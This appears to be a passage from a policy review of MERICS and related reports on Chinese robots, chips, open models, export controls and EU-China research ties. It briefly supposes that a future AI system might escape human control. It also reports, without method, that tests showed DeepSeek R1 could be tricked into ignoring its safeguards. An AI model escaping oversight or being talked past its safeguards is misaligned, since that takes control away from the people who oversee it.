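Robots are a good test of this policy, and MERICS's *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, April 2026) examines them. China made 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, about 90 percent of the world total, compared with 556,000 ordinary industrial robots. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, said humanoids in factories were only half as efficient as people. Humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. A Chinese securities firm calculated that they would pay for themselves at 160,000 yuan, which is two years' wages for one worker. Unitree's G1 already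 sells for less, at about €11,650, so price cannot be the only obstacle to wider use.

More broadly, the report finds that China is strong in robot hardware and weak in the software that controls it. Most major Chinese robot makers use Nvidia's chips and development tools, which US export controls have not yet focused on. German and Japanese companies supply 90 percent of one kind of precision screw. But the analysts also point to electric cars, where state-supported Chinese manufacturers began with cheap vehicles, gradually mastered the technology and then moved into the global market.

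In June 2026 Chang described a similar approach to language models in MERICS's *China's AI competition strategy*. Chinese companies offer decent models that anyone can download, and they charge very little per token, the small unit of text used for billing. Since late 2025, users of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have downloaded Chinese models more often than American ones. Fortune reported that Chinese models had also overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, a model marketplace. Chang sees the same commercial weakness as García Herrero, because the platforms that host the models keep much of the income from foreign users.

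### Running models and training them

Much of the disagreement about Chinese chips comes from treating training and running AI models as the same task. To train a large model, developers keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, and a single failure can interrupt the whole run. Running a finished model is less demanding because its weights no longer change, a small group of chips can handle each request, and engineers can tune the software to one type of chip. Chang and colleagues called Huawei's chips especially unsuitable for large training runs and noted that DeepSeek considered the Ascend 910C inadequate for training.

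Beijing has since pushed companies harder to buy Chinese chips. In December 2025 Chang wrote that the government was offering energy subsidies to data centres that used domestic chips, which consume more power. She called this "a giant bet" and expected domestic output to stay far below demand. The next month, after Washington relaxed its export controls, Beijing allowed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to order about 400,000 of Nvidia's much stronger H200 chips. In MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, Chang described this as a "reality check" for China's chip ambitions.

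Despite the permission, *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, from ETO, a technology observatory at Georgetown University, found that the companies had not yet placed orders and that Beijing was considering a quota of domestic chips for each one. Demand for Nvidia's chips still remained strong. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a Chinese press report from June that large companies were increasingly buying the export-controlled B300 directly.

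The biggest change since the 2025 report is in running models. In early December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei hardware. Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for the model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek's own figures, reported by the Chinese business journalist 叶 (2026) in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, put the typical wait for an answer to begin at 277 milliseconds, with an average input of 98,000 tokens, and revenue per card at 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. Caching helps considerably to keep the wait short, as DeepSeek could reuse earlier calculations for 97.2 percent of the input, according to *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) in 科技日报, China's official science newspaper.

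Huawei's software is therefore a smaller obstacle than it was in 2025, at least for running models. But DeepSeek has not given up Nvidia. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported in October that DeepSeek's system supports both companies' chips. The announcement does not show that Ascend chips can train a leading model, but they could still help indirectly. Zhong Xinlong of the research institute CCID told the science newspaper that moving everyday traffic to Chinese chips could free the most powerful processors for developing new models.

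Chang's forecast about output has held up. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A comparison of two sites is weak evidence about national totals, but Epoch AI's explanation matches that of MERICS. Both say that China has plenty of energy, while Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best ones are less energy-efficient. On memory chips, Hmaidi wrote in MERICS's *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot to AI* that Chinese manufacturers were gaining ground in ordinary products but were not at the cutting edge for AI.

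### Do chips matter as much as MERICS thinks?

China trails the United States by much less in models than in computing capacity. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In cybersecurity, open-weight models were six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). These results support the 2025 finding that China was closing in on the United States in models.

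Some analysts conclude that focusing on chips misses how China adapts. The EU Institute for Security Studies wrote in July 2025 that R1 had challenged the assumption that a country short of advanced chips could not build a frontier model. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that export controls limit China's access in the short term but make its drive for domestic technology more urgent and better coordinated. *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance*, a commentary in Australia's The Strategist, argues that success depends partly on chips and partly on how well China can use its industry to deploy AI at scale, as it did electric cars and solar power. Zhong thinks Chinese chips can compete commercially before they individually match foreign ones, if software and costs make up the difference.

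MERICS does not base its argument on chips alone; its overview of Chinese AI also suggests that Chinese models may prove "good enough" for industrial and military uses. But in early 2025 MERICS's *DeepSeek + US China policy under Trump + Real estate* predicted that US chip export controls would "only bite later", because DeepSeek had built R1 before they took full effect. Almost two years on, the controls have not opened a wide gap between Chinese and American models. Chinese companies have kept obtaining Nvidia processors, legally and illegally, so this does not prove that chips matter little. Nobody yet knows how well these companies would do with Chinese chips alone.

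### A limit on open models

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters, which adds to the grounds for worry about Beijing's support for open models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

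The draft would leave most of the strategy Chang described in June intact. Foreign developers could keep models they have already downloaded, and Chinese companies could continue selling access online. But officials would gain a say over which new models companies may release abroad, and a European company that builds on a Chinese model could not be sure of getting the next version.

### What Europe should learn

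Chang and colleagues advise Europe against trying to build an entire AI stack of its own. China accepts considerable waste in return for strategic independence, yet it has still struggled to make competitive chips. They think Europe's most urgent need is data infrastructure on which companies can use AI. Europe could then train smaller, specialised models on its abundant industrial data, and in semiconductors it should build on the niches where it is already strong. *What can Europe learn from China's critical-tech innovation push?* (2025), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, points instead to Europe's fragmented research and its companies' slowness to adopt advances made elsewhere, which better data centres alone would not fix.

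The analysts also want Europe to decide deliberately whether to build on Chinese models, whose developers must meet the party's censorship and security demands. In June, Chang warned that Europe could quickly come to depend on cheap Chinese models and that European talent could end up improving them. Hmaidi sees a similar risk in memory chips, and advises companies to build up stocks and keep buying from Western suppliers even where Chinese ones are cheaper.

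One conclusion from 2025 has held up less well. The report found that efforts to make AI companies serve a nationalist agenda "rarely bear fruit", and cited DeepSeek as proof of what a private company can do with little state support. DeepSeek has since helped make Huawei's chips commercially useful, which is largely what Beijing wanted. It may have done so mainly because American controls made Nvidia's chips hard to get, but that would still mean that political pressure, from Washington as well as Beijing, can change what developers choose.

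## Europe's AI ties with China

European and Chinese scientists have worked together on AI since at least 1997, when a French-Chinese laboratory opened, partly to help Chinese researchers publish abroad. In *AI Entanglements*, published in November 2023, Arcesati, Chang and colleagues measured how far such ties had grown and asked which were dangerous. Hmaidi co-wrote the study, which the German Foreign Office supported.

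The analysts found 36,951 English-language papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author at an institution in China or Hong Kong and one in the EU, Britain, Norway or Switzerland. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for AI terms and kept the papers that OpenAlex had tagged as AI. They used Crunchbase, which tracks startup funding, to study investment, and public information to profile joint laboratories. They also approached about 40 researchers and business people, eight of whom agreed to anonymous interviews.

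The collection is very broad. The search terms in the annex by Arcesati and colleagues include "algorithm", and OpenAlex tagged 28 percent of the papers as quantum mechanics and 25 percent as machine learning, though some of those tags are probably wrong. The total is best understood as a count of papers that touch on AI, which is why the analysts call them "AI-relevant". The annex also wrongly lists Clemson University, which is in South Carolina, as British.

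### Does Britain depend on China?

Joint papers by European and Chinese researchers more than doubled between 2017 and 2021, rising from around 5 to 10 percent of Europe's AI output. British researchers took part in 17,266 of these papers, or 47 percent, and Germans in 12 percent. In 2021, papers with Chinese partners made up 21 percent of British AI output, while papers with British partners averaged 3 percent of China's English-language output. Arcesati and colleagues concluded that researchers in China contribute more to British AI research than British researchers do to China's, and that this might be a sign of dependency.

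Both percentages count the same kind of joint papers but divide them by different totals. Suppose British researchers publish 1,000 papers in a year and Chinese researchers 7,000, and that 210 of these are joint. The joint papers are then 21 percent of the British total and 3 percent of the Chinese total, even if each side did half the work. The actual figures are less directly comparable, because the British one covers only 2021 and the Chinese one is a five-year average. The comparison also omits papers in Chinese-language journals, which made up roughly 80 percent of China's output in 2020. Including them would lower the Chinese share to below 1 percent.

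The gap therefore shows mainly that China publishes far more than Britain. Losing a fifth of its AI papers would still hurt Britain, but a count of papers cannot show whether British authors would have found other partners. The analysts think many authors at European institutions are Chinese students and postdocs, so Britain may depend less on institutions in China than on Chinese researchers working in Britain, some of whom might stay if formal cooperation ended.

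Funding is better evidence of an imbalance, since Chinese sources account for 79 percent of the funding that the papers disclose. But only about half the papers disclose any, and those that do name between two and three sources on average, so authors who list every grant count for more in that figure.

### Military and police partners

To find risky papers, the analysts searched for words such as "biometrics" or "target tracking" and kept the papers with a co-author at a Chinese institution linked to the military, the police or state hacking. They printed 34 examples but did not say how many papers met both conditions. They did not publish the keyword lists for this step either, so others cannot repeat the search.

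The much larger figure of 16,386 papers, or 44 percent, is based only on affiliation and includes every paper with a co-author at a Chinese institution that the military runs or has close ties to. Most of these partners are nominally civilian. The study's table of military-linked partners has 13,974 entries. Of these, 10,051 belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities under the industry ministry that supply researchers and staff to the defence industry. Another 1,081 belong to the National University of Defense Technology, which the military runs. The table's total is lower than 16,386 even though it counts a paper twice if two such partners took part, and the study contains no explanation for the difference.

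A co-author's employer does not show what a paper is for. Researchers at these universities also work on medicine and the environment, and the analysts found many joint papers on such subjects. The list also misses some military research, because the analysts left out Tsinghua University, which trains military students and does important military AI work. Funding is a more direct sign, and only seven papers listed China's main programme for basic defence research as a funder. But affiliation is still a good reason to look more closely, because people working on a project can pass on knowledge that never appears in the published paper.

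In 2022 a researcher at the Bundeswehr University Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, wrote a paper with colleagues at a Chinese military university on using machine learning to identify buildings in overhead images. The analysts note that both automated targeting and ordinary map-making need this ability. The collaboration is worrying because both institutions are military, but the analysts present no evidence that anyone used the work in a weapon.

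The surveillance example has a clearer link to a likely user. In 2021 a researcher at the University of Huddersfield and colleagues in Xi'an proposed a way to detect "abnormal" behaviour in video footage. The Xi'an university runs joint laboratories with China's Ministry of Public Security, so the police could easily have learned of the method, though again the study does not show that they used it.

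### Investment and laboratories

Investors played a much smaller part than researchers. Between 2017 and 2022, Chinese investors joined 98 of 8,037 funding deals for European AI companies, or 1.2 percent. European investors joined 81 of 2,165 deals in China, or 3.7 percent, while American investors joined 17 percent of Chinese AI deals in a similar period. The Chinese deals with European investors raised about €11.2 billion and the European deals with Chinese investors about €1.4 billion, but these sums include money from all investors in the deals. The Chinese share is probably too low, since Crunchbase classifies investors by registered headquarters, and many Chinese-controlled funds are registered outside China.

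A British private equity firm helped lead a funding round for Marknum, whose main customers are Chinese police forces, including in Xinjiang. SynSense, a Zurich spin-off that makes chips modelled on the brain, received €200,000 in EU research funding and reportedly moved its headquarters to China in 2020.

Companies set up laboratories to find talent and be near customers. Siemens opened its first AI laboratory outside Germany in Beijing in 2019. That year, Huawei promised to spend €100 million over five years on AI in Europe. Its researchers wrote 534 papers with European partners during the study period, and its Dublin laboratory worked on recognising people in video. The analysts thought Siemens should be able to stay in Beijing, but wanted Huawei to be open about its European projects so that people could debate them.

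### From recalibration to exclusion

Arcesati and colleagues recommended that Europe "recalibrate" its ties rather than sever them. They accepted that governments should cut off the riskiest partnerships, but wanted researchers to judge most cases by both the partner and the project. Researchers would need advice to do this, and the study describes two scientists who received it in time. One turned down iFlytek, a speech recognition company that supplies the Chinese police, and the other dropped a plan to invite a specialist in killer drones. The analysts also suggested careful screening of staff, updated export controls and a first survey of European investment in Chinese AI. In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to carry out such a survey for AI, chips and quantum technology.

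EU governments adopted a recommendation on research security in May 2024. It treats foreign interference in research as a threat to European values as well as economic interests, but it does not bind universities. The EU has been stricter with its own research programme, Horizon Europe, which is worth about €93.5 billion. A draft of the programme's plan for 2026 and 2027 barred Chinese organisations from three areas: health, civil security, and digital technology, industry and space. According to Science|Business, it also shut out the Seven Sons completely. CEIAS reported that in AI, chips and quantum technology, the ban would extend to EU-based organisations under Chinese control.

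The Commission adopted the main plan in December 2025, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European Commission adopts main Horizon Europe Work Programme for 2026–2027* (2025). *Excluding China from 'Horizon Europe' Backfires* (Zhong and Hu, 2026), an article in China's official science newspaper, listed AI among the fields closed to China and said that climate change, biodiversity and food remained open. The Next Web's *The EU's strategic rebalancing of research partnerships with China* (2026) described the change as a loss of eligibility for EU funding. But the Chinese government has paid for Chinese partners in EU projects since 2015, so they have mainly lost the right to take part.

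The exclusion is blunter than the policy MERICS had proposed. It rules out joint health projects, although the 2023 study had named drug discovery and cancer detection among the benefits of cooperation. It may also have little effect on most joint research. The analysts counted just 49 EU-funded projects related to AI with Chinese partners, and most joint papers came from contacts between individual researchers without a formal agreement between their institutions. Arcesati (2026), in *EU*, cites the exclusion as an example of Europe's move from openness to "de-risking", which means reducing dangerous dependence on China without cutting ties altogether, but does not say whether the exclusion goes too far.

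Germany has relied more on advice. Wessling and Bartsch (2026) report in *Germany* that the government agreed on a research security framework in late 2025 and plans a national research security platform and a network to provide independent expertise on China. Many scientists are resisting tighter limits. In a Max Planck Society survey, 55 percent of respondents called cooperation with China important or essential to their work. 205 German universities and colleges have Chinese partners.

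Britain had an advisory service for researchers before the 2023 study appeared. Wessling and Bartsch (2026) write in *Executive Summary* that Britain's research ties with China have since come under growing political pressure and are likely to become more limited. This matters more for the total number of joint papers than the German debate does, given Britain's share of them.

### How European countries differ

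*Fragmented Europe* (Bartsch and Wessling, 2026), published in June 2026, examines how 21 EU countries and Britain deal with China as a technological power. Two MERICS staff members edited it for the European Think-tank Network on China, and specialists from many institutes wrote the chapters. Most governments now recognise the risks of depending on Chinese technology, but they disagree about what to do and how much to pay for it.

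| Group | Countries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Most affected by China's rise | Britain, France, Germany, Italy | France wants more European capacity in AI and quantum technology, which limits cooperation with China and the United States |
| Highly exposed, with differing policies | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Netherlands, Poland, Sweden | Denmark has tightened its research guidelines and restricted Chinese 5G, drones and surveillance technology |
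| Put cooperation first | Hungary, Ireland, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain | Spain wants Chinese investment in batteries but limits Chinese equipment in core 5G networks |
| Limited engagement | Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovenia | Romanian public institutions installed Chinese cameras with little debate |

The grouping mixes a country's exposure with its attitude to cooperation, so it is a rough guide at best. Lithuania and Slovenia are in the same group, but Lithuania is among the most alarmed countries in Europe, while Slovenia increasingly sees China as an attractive partner. The report covers cars, batteries and telecoms at least as much as AI, and it does not show whether joint AI research has fallen since 2022.

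The Netherlands has tightened security while continuing to cooperate with China. Its intelligence services call China the biggest threat to Dutch knowledge security, and since 2022 a national contact point has advised universities and companies on risky partnerships. Yet in 2023 the Dutch renewed an agreement on scientific cooperation with China. Lantink and Dams of the Clingendael Institute, writing in the volume edited by di Carlo, note that Dutch rules avoid naming any country.

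### Arcesati's case for talking about frontier AI

In the same volume, published in December 2025, Arcesati argued for limited cooperation with China on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. She thinks rivalry between the United States and China pushes both to put speed before safety, because neither will slow down without assurance that the other will too. Criminals and hackers can misuse advanced models, and a future system might escape human control, a risk she argues neither the EU nor China has the tools to deal with.

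She thinks only some of these risks are suitable for joint work. Several EU countries have blamed the Chinese government for cyberattacks, so the two sides can do little about hacking beyond telling each other their concerns. She sees more room for talks on keeping AI from helping terrorists and other non-state groups obtain weapons of mass destruction, which both sides have reason to fear.

Cooperation can itself be dangerous, because if European and Chinese experts tested models together, one side might obtain dual-use technology or learn about weaknesses in systems that its rival uses. Arcesati therefore suggests topics that experts can discuss without revealing such details, including emergency preparedness, funding for safety research and good practice in assessing risks. She also includes frameworks for testing models, which seems to carry the same danger unless experts discuss how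 to design tests without sharing the results. Officials would need enough technical knowledge to keep the two apart.

This is one reason she wants more expertise on China in the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and in its national counterparts. In her view, their staff should study advanced Chinese systems and talk to companies such as DeepSeek. She also wants European governments to give political backing to Track 2 dialogues, in which experts who are not officials meet informally. Leading Chinese and Western scientists already hold such meetings, but she concedes that the meetings rarely influence policy. Political backing might get officials to listen to the experts, but it would not remove the mistrust between Washington and Beijing that she considers the main obstacle.

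### DeepSeek R1 under the AI Act

Arcesati uses DeepSeek's R1 to show how European rules can miss a risky model. The security company Qualys tested whether users could trick R1 into ignoring its safeguards, and the model failed more than half of the tests. Yet R1 was below the AI Act's threshold for "systemic risk", above which developers must test their models against such attacks, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

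She refers to R1's size, but the threshold is about training. The Act presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. A standard estimate multiplies the number of parameters that work on each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Each parameter takes about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training software corrects it. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and its technical report on V3 gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

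6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a third of the threshold. To reach it, the further training that turned V3 into R1 would have had to use twice as much computing as V3's original training, but DeepSeek says it used only a small fraction of that. Anyone can check the number of parameters because the weights are public, but outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek for the number of training tokens. V3 would have needed about 45 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

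The result depends heavily on the model's design. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters. If it used all of them for each token, the same calculation would give about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the threshold. A fixed threshold will miss more good models as developers learn to train them with fewer operations.

R1 is weaker evidence against the AI Act as a whole. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for example because it has many users, and Arcesati acknowledges that the law has some flexibility. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, seven months after R1's release. Her claim that European regulators have focused too narrowly on privacy is better supported. Italy's regulator blocked DeepSeek's app in early 2025 on data protection grounds.

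### Too strict or too open?

The Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a Beijing think tank, complains in the same volume that governments apply digital rules selectively and use security as a pretext to target foreign competitors. Its chapter is about TikTok and data rules and hardly deals with frontier AI. CCG calls for independent audits of algorithms and the same standards for companies of every nationality. Its complaint applies better to India's ban on TikTok than to the EU. CCG cites a preliminary finding from October 2025 that TikTok had broken EU transparency rules, but the European Commission reached the same finding about Meta, an American company.

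Wei Shen and Jun Lu, two other Chinese scholars in the volume, are less critical. They say that Europe's research security rules are not aimed only at China and could make cooperation easier by clarifying what is allowed. They propose small pilot projects and a joint working group on research security.

According to Wessling and Bartsch, German security circles think Europe is still too open and want more caution to keep technology from leaking. The 2023 study contains some of the best evidence for this view. An export control officer at a European university told the analysts that its scientists routinely did "clearly dual-use" AI research with Chinese partners linked to the military or security services, and that most of it was not basic research, which is exempt from EU export controls. Judging each project also takes expertise that many institutions lack. Of the 527 German institutions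 with joint papers, 370 had fewer than ten, so few of those 370 can have had much practice. A ban on certain partners is easier to apply, although it also stops harmless work.

These objections apply more to joint research than to the talks Arcesati proposed. It is unclear whether such talks have followed. Her June 2026 chapter on the EU mentions none, but it is mostly about chips, batteries and solar equipment. An EU-China committee on science and technology had already resumed work when she made her proposals. In May 2026 Erik Kurzweil, a senior EU diplomat, said in Beijing that the EU was "ready to engage" if China did the same. Some European countries have gone further on their own. Britain's AI Security Institute has held exchanges with Chinese counterparts, and France sent its special envoy for AI to the Shanghai conference in 2025.
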